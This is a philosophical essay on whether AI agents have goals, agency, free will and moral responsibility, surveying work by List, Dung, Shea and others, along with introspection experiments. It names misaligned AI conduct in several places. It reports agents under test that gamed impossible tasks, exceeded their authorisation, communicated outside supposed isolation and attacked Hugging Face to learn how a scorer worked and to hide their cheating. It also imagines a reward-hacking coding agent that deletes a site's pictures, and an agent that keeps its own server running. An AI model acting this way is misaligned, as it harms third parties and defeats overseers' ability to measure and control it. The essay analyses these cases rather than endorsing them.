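Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?*, a philosopher's article that first appeared in The Conversation, argues for this view in roughly four steps:

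1. An agent acts towards goals of its own, so nobody else has to stand behind them.
2. The people who program and instruct an AI system set the goals that ultimately drive it.
3. The system can develop sub-goals, but these mean nothing apart from the human goals they serve.
4. So an AI system is not an agent.

On this view, a thermostat regulates the temperature without having the goal of doing so, just as a book contains words that refer to things without having the goal of referring to them. The article compares an AI system's sub-goals to a footballer's. Running past a defender matters because the player wants to score, and moving a ball across a line counts as scoring only if someone is playing football.

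The article also explains that living things can originate goals because their thinking grew out of the processes that rebuild their bodies and keep them alive, beginning with simple signals about food and warmth. An AI system's processing has no such connection with the hardware it runs on. The article does not rule out that an artificial form of life might one day have a mind.

Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines* quotes three other critics, Goddu, Noë and Thompson, as calling models "our tools, constructed to serve our interests and values". Even Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland, who argue in *The Emergent Mind* that human minds and language models rest on similar principles, partly agree. Science and Culture Today's *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?* (2026) quotes them as writing that today's AI systems "generally lack goal systems of their own". The goals belong largely to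 the designers, who choose the training data and the rewards, though Suri thinks engineers could someday give AI systems their own goal systems.

In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros also argue that language models don't fully meet the conditions for agency that Barandiaran had helped to propose: individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry. A language model lacks individuality because its activity neither produces nor directly affects the model. It lacks normativity because it doesn't generate its own norms or goals. It only partly meets the condition of asymmetry because it isn't the lasting source of its exchanges with the world. They describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks". A coding agent comes closer to meeting the asymmetry condition, since it may act for hours after a single instruction, but the other two objections still apply.

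In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) distinguish whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the standards it uses are its own. They think that language models meet neither criterion, because these models imitate human text and need outside signals to judge whether their output is good. A coding agent does check its work by running tests. The test results are outside signals, but animals also rely on outside signals, as when a dog smells that its bowl is empty. The more serious objection is that the standard isn't the agent's own, because someone else decided what counts as passing.

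Shea (2026) takes a middle position in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*. He thinks AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but that people impose these from outside, whereas organisms have purposes of their own. He denies that this view is prejudiced in favour of biology, because AI systems could develop purposes of their own and already show "tiny hints" of doing so. If he is right, premise 2 is true of current AI systems but not necessarily of future ones.

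### An employee, a guide dog and a gallery

Premise 3, that a sub-goal means nothing without the human goal above it, seems less secure than premise 2. The clerk who files his company's papers only for the wages is still acting. A defender of the argument will say he is acting because he has a goal of his own above the company's.

A guide dog that leads a blind woman round a ladder on the pavement does not know that she is going to work. Her goal explains why anyone trained the dog, but avoiding the ladder also serves something the dog wants, perhaps food or praise. The same sub-goal can therefore serve different purposes for the dog and the woman.

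Both cases are consistent with the article's argument, because the clerk and the dog each care about something. But then the argument depends little on the claim about sub-goals. It depends mainly on whether the AI system has a top-level goal of its own, like the clerk's wages or the dog's dinner.

Training might give an AI system a goal of its own. Suppose developers trained a coding agent by rewarding it whenever a site's measured loading time fell. Deleting pictures lowers the time most, so the agent deletes every picture in a site owner's gallery. This serves no goal of the owner's, since nobody visits a gallery without pictures, and the developers didn't want it either. But the goal of shortening the loading time does explain it. That goal came from people, but nobody wants the agent to have it in this form, so in one sense it is the agent's own.

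A critic can answer with a thermostat whose dial has slipped from 20 °C to 26 °C. It now heats the room to a temperature that nobody chose, but we call this a fault and don't credit the thermostat with a goal of its own. So independence from what people want isn't enough to make a goal the system's own. The argument again depends on the claim that something must be at stake for the system.

### What an AI system could lose

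The philosopher Thomas Nagel thinks that AI systems have nothing at stake. *For Thomas Nagel, AI Consciousness Is "Just Ridiculous"* (Science and Culture Today, 2026) quotes a Wired interview in which he says that things can be good or bad for a cockroach but not for an AI system, because the system has no mental life. He expects a mind to need something like a nervous system, and says that data centres have nothing in common with one. Nagel therefore rejects functional criteria for consciousness, and someone who accepts them will want to know what a nervous system does that a computer couldn't.

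On one theory of wellbeing, things go well for someone to the extent that their desires are satisfied. If that theory is right, a system that literally wanted a shorter loading time would have something at stake whenever the time changed. Having something at stake would then follow from having desires, so we couldn't make it a condition for having them. We would still have to settle whether the system literally wants anything, which McCarthy and Searle disagreed about in the case of the thermostat.

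The accounts based on self-maintenance give a clearer test. When an ordinary coding agent finishes a task, the software stops and the model's weights stay in storage, whether the agent succeeded or failed. But if an agent rented its own server for £30 a day and paid for it by repairing websites, the server would shut down when the money ran out. The agent's activity would keep it running, and it could look for better-paid work when its balance was low, so it would meet both requirements that distinguished the bacterium from the candle flame.

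Nave could reply that the agent, like the electricity grid, is still intact after a shutdown and can start again once somebody pays. We could get around this by having the server erase the only copy of the agent when the money runs out. But it would be strange if erasing that copy turned a tool into an agent. Either self-maintenance isn't enough for agency, or it has to involve more than paying a bill, perhaps even the constant rebuilding that a cell does. Shea's idea of a gradual path fits this example better than a single threshold does.

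### Choice and control

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, approaches the subject without asking where a system's goals came from. He proposes that a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Intentional agency: it can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it has different courses of action to choose from.
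- Causal control: its intentional states make the difference to what it does.

List thinks that judges look for something like these conditions when they distinguish a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker. Judges don't require that the criminal could break the laws of nature or had chosen his whole character. To decide whether an AI system meets the conditions, List asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to view it as meeting them. This resembles Dennett's intentional stance, but List treats success in explaining a system this way as evidence that it is an agent, not as what makes it one, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability itself.

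The second condition seems to conflict with determinism, since a deterministic program can only do one thing next. List's answer is to distinguish between levels of description. Suppose a system has four detailed states. It is considering an offer in states 1 and 2, accepts it in state 3, and refuses it in state 4. State 1 always leads to state 3, and state 2 always leads to state 4. The detailed state determines what will happen, but the description "considering an offer" is compatible with both outcomes. List holds that the possibilities at this higher level of description are the ones that matter for free will.

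The same reasoning gives a rolling die six possibilities, but nobody thinks a die chooses. List's view does not imply that it does, because he attributes choices only to systems best explained as intentional agents. He argues that such explanations already assume that the agent has options, so the second condition adds less to the first than listing them separately suggests.

Causal control requires that the agent would not have performed the action without the relevant mental state, and would have performed it with that state in other similar circumstances. List raises his arm in a committee because he intends to vote yes, and he would keep it down if he didn't intend to. We could test the coding agent similarly by giving it evidence that the pictures load quickly and the site's database is slow. If it then leaves the pictures alone and works on the database, its representation of the cause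 made the difference.

List denies that thermostats and chess computers have free will, because we can explain their behavior at least as simply without mentioning choice. This is convincing for the thermostat but less so for the chess computer. He suggests describing the chess computer by a rule that takes each position on the board to the next. But, as with AlphaGo, the only short way to state the rule is to mention what the program is trying to achieve. List concedes in a footnote that someone could make this objection.

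A more common worry is that many AI systems act only when someone prompts them. List compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. He also imagines a drone that watches a coastline for a long time and responds to threats nobody defined in advance. On his account, how much initiative a system can take depends on how complex, flexible and long-term its objectives are.

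List doesn't claim that any current system has free will, though he notes that Frank Martela has claimed that agents built on language models do. The evidence on the first condition is mixed. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Levinstein argues that language models meet key conditions for representing things, but finds the evidence inconclusive on whether they have robust dispositions to act.

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* separates several things that List's conditions combine. It profiles each system on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning and intentionality. Minimal autonomy requires only that a system can start its own behaviour, as a cat does and ChatGPT doesn't. At a higher level, a system learns enough to develop goals that its designer didn't deliberately give it. The agent that deleted the gallery's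 pictures may have partly reached this level, although it needed a prompt to begin.

Intentionality, Dung's most demanding dimension, is the ability to act for reasons. Dung reports an argument by Patrick Butlin that some reinforcement learners already have it. These systems represent each action's likely result and how valuable it would be, and choose accordingly. A delivery robot that does this can stop going to a shop as soon as it learns that nobody there needs parcels. A robot that has learned only that turning left at the corner usually leads to reward would keep turning left for a while after the shop stopped needing deliveries. Butlin says that the first kind of system acts on facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals.

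Dung objects that parts of our brains make similar calculations when we reach for a cup, and we don't think those parts act for reasons. Dung suggests that acting for reasons may also require a system to represent its reasons as reasons, reflect on them, and approve or reject them. A system could therefore meet List's conditions even if it didn't have reasons in this fuller sense and pursued only the goals people gave it. So List can be right about free will even if Information Age is right about whose goals AI systems serve.

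### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform AI developers use to share models. Nautilus' *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn't Human-Like?* (2026) reports that 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate although OpenAI thought they were isolated, and that about 700 later joined the attack. The agents went well beyond what anyone had authorised, but they were pursuing an assigned task.

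An article in Social Europe uses the incident to argue that such systems have no real agency. It defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and proposes testing whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. According to the article, 30 to 40% of the test tasks were impossible to solve as instructed. The agents found a way to cheat, wrongly assumed that a scorer would mark them down for it, and attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked and to conceal what they had done. The article argues that real agents would have questioned such absurd tasks or broken out to be free, whereas these agents broke out to do better on the test.

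People also carry out absurd orders. The article replies that a person who does so has to overcome her own judgement, values or discomfort, and that this is why we hold her responsible. An AI system has nothing to overcome, because it has no ends of its own that an order could conflict with.

This reading assumes that anything with goals of its own would want to be free, but a collie that herds sheep all day and never runs away still wants something. The word "obedience" also doesn't really fit the agents' behaviour. The developers presumably wanted an accurate measurement of what the agents could do, and cheating spoiled it. If the agents were after a good score, then, like the agent that emptied the gallery, they were pursuing something close to what their developers wanted but not the same.

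The refusals are harder for the article to explain. A minority of the agents declined to take part, saying that the attack was unethical and outside their task. The article answers that the same models refused in some runs and joined in others, which suggests statistical variation rather than a principled position. Whether this follows depends on what we count as the agent. If the model is the agent, it was inconsistent, but if each run is a separate agent, with its own messages and record of events, then some agents refused and others didn't, as people in a crowd might. List says that free will belongs to the whole choice-making system and not to the computer, but this doesn't settle whether that system is a model, a run or the entire group.

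Agents whose behavior varies between runs can still respond to reasons. Suppose agents refused to attack a company in 15% of runs, but in 1% when the company had given permission and in 40% when a hospital depended on the company's computers. Each refusal would still partly depend on chance, but the pattern would show that permission and harm affected what the agents did. If the rate were the same in all three situations, the article's explanation would be much more plausible.

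Even a sensible pattern of refusals might be shallow. Raphaël Millière criticizes current training for teaching models to refuse certain requests without giving them the reasoning they need when norms conflict in a new situation (reported in Fleig-Goldstein 2026, *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*). A model may have learned to produce phrases about ethics because its developers rewarded those phrases. But people also learn what to refuse from parents and teachers, so being taught to refuse doesn't by itself show that a model's refusals aren't its own.

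Refusal is hard to use as a test of agency. If any refusal counts, a cash machine passes the test by rejecting a wrong PIN. If only refusals based on the system's own values count, we have to know whether it has such values before we can apply the test.

List's approach suggests a different reading of the attack. The Social Europe article itself attributes the attack to the agents' false assumption that there was a scorer. Without that assumption, they would have had no reason to find out how the scorer worked. Their representation of a scorer seems to have made the difference to what they did, which is what causal control requires. The agents could also have reported that the tasks were impossible, and it is hard to explain why they attacked another company instead without mentioning what they were trying to achieve. On this reading, the agents had options and exercised control even if they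 never questioned the goal.

None of this shows that the agents had experiences. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith told Nautilus that the incident did not change his view of AI consciousness, because such systems can have extraordinary abilities without even the beginnings of an inner life.

### Experiments on introspection

To have a will in the sense described earlier, a system must be able to evaluate its own motives. *Machine Intentions* discusses the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker's argument that machines can't do this. She argues that an original agent must be able to form intentions, which takes an irreducible first-person perspective, and that machines necessarily lack one. It is unclear what evidence could show that a machine has such a perspective, but experimenters can test whether a model's reports about its internal states depend on those states or only repeat the sort of thing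 people say about themselves.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic carried out such tests in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of internal activity that a concept produces in a model, then added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the thought before writing anything about the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the answer from its own words.

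Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the concept at the most favourable place and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. The false-positive rate matters as much as the success rate, because a model that always reported an injected thought would appear to detect every injection.

A model that gives no false positives in 100 trials could still have a false positive rate of up to about 3%. Suppose the rate is 3% and one conversation in 100 contains an injected concept. The model would then correctly report a thought in 0.2% of conversations and wrongly report one in about 3%, so most of its reports would be false. Nobody could yet rely on such reports to find out what is going on inside a model.

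In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into a model's side of a conversation and asked the model whether it had intended the word. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, it more often accepted the word as its own. Its answer therefore seems to have depended on something like a record of what it had been about to say, and not only on the text.

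Lindsey also found that models have some control over their internal states. He asked them to write a given sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The activity associated with aquariums was stronger than when he told them not to think about aquariums, but it was above its usual level in both cases.

Ely Hahami and colleagues later reproduced part of this result in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025). They found the same 20% success rate in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, but performance fell sharply when they changed the task slightly, for example by asking the model to pick the injected concept from several options. The model was much better at judging how strong an injection was, choosing the right one of four levels up to 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

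The wording of a question can also keep a model from showing an ability it has. *Latent Introspection* (2026), by Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, studied a Qwen model that normally denied having had a concept injected. When the researchers gave it accurate information about how a model might introspect, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to nearly 40%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it detected nothing.

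Noticing the concept of bread is still very different from noticing that one wants bread. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues studied something closer to a motive. They trained a language model on examples of risky economic choices that never described the choices as risky. When they later asked the model about itself, it described itself as inclined to take risks, a tendency it had learned about without being told in words.

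The dieter who wonders whether she started dieting only because a colleague did also asks whether that is a good reason, and her answer can change what she does next. Researchers could look for this in a model by training it to take risks, asking whether it approves of doing so, and checking whether its answer predicts its choices when nobody mentions risk. If the model condemned gambling but kept gambling, it might resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict, or it might only be repeating what people usually say about gambling. The experiments on injected concepts can't distinguish these possibilities, because they test detection and control on request, not whether a model judges its motives against a standard.

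### Who answers for the harm

List distinguishes free will from moral responsibility. He thinks great apes plausibly have free will in his sense, but we don't hold animals responsible as we do people because they largely lack the capacity for moral thought. An AI system could likewise make choices without being a fitting target for blame.

Fleig-Goldstein argues that an AI system can be accountable if it is committed strongly enough to the relevant norms. Being committed to a norm doesn't require always following it, since we hold people accountable precisely when they have violated one. A system can also follow a norm without being committed to anything, as a driverless car may when it stops at every red light. Someone with a commitment must be prepared to criticise herself, or accept criticism, when she falls short, and to try to do better. A tendency to acquire a habit isn't a commitment,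 since a potential addict isn't committed to taking drugs.

Looking for commitments inside an AI system is hard because we would first have to identify its beliefs and desires. Fleig-Goldstein thinks this will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future, and points out that the programs researchers use to detect a model's beliefs can fail on something as basic as negation. He therefore proposes a behavioural criterion called "meta-reflection". A system has meta-reflection towards a goal if, when its internal limits change, it changes its way of thinking so that it keeps performing as well as its resources allow. For example, a tired driver who knows her reactions have slowed might leave a bigger gap to the car in front.

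Fleig-Goldstein claims that this capacity is both necessary and sufficient for a commitment. It is hard to accept that it is sufficient. A chess program that loses half its computing power might switch to a method that examines fewer moves but chooses them better. It would then maintain the best play it could manage, yet it doesn't seem committed to good chess, and it would make no sense to reproach it for a careless move. Fleig-Goldstein could say that the program's commitment is very weak because it copes with only a few kinds of limit. But the tired driver also accepts that she ought to drive safely, and it isn't obvious that more flexibility would give the program anything equivalent.

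The right response to a broken thermostat is to repair it. Correcting current AI agents also looks more like repair than blame. Once a run ends and the software clears its text, criticism can't change what that agent does next. Developers can retrain the model without needing it to accept that it did wrong. An agent with a lasting memory could at least record a criticism and act on it later, which is a little closer to how people respond to blame.

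Both Information Age and Social Europe conclude that people are responsible for what AI agents do. Social Europe adds that we should avoid attributing real agency to these systems, because we might then hold them responsible instead of their makers or operators. But the makers' responsibility doesn't depend on whether the systems have real agency. Employers often have to pay for harm their employees cause at work, and a dog's owner may have to pay when it bites someone, although employees and dogs have goals of their own. If OpenAI's agents turned out to have goals of their own, OpenAI would still have built them and set them the task.

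We can therefore assess OpenAI's part in the attack on Hugging Face before deciding whether the agents had goals and a will of their own. According to Social Europe, the agents had begun to coordinate and hack during training in May. Training reinforced this behaviour, and nobody discovered it for more than two months. Even if nobody intended the attack, it is reasonable to ask whether OpenAI should have checked that the tasks were solvable and noticed sooner what the agents were doing.

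More people are involved when the public uses an agent. If the agent deletes the gallery's pictures, the developer may be at fault for rewarding a shorter loading time regardless of the harm done, and the owner for letting the agent delete files without a backup. How much each should pay seems to depend mainly on what each could have foreseen and prevented. There may also be harms that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Philosophers call such cases a "responsibility gap", because no person seems to be at fault and it isn't appropriate to blame the machine.

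In many countries, the law makes someone who keeps a dangerous animal pay for the harm it does, even if they took every reasonable precaution. A similar rule for AI agents would compensate a company whose systems an agent damaged, without requiring a court to decide whether the agent had a goal of its own. The rule would leave open whether anyone deserved blame, and in some cases it may be that nobody did.
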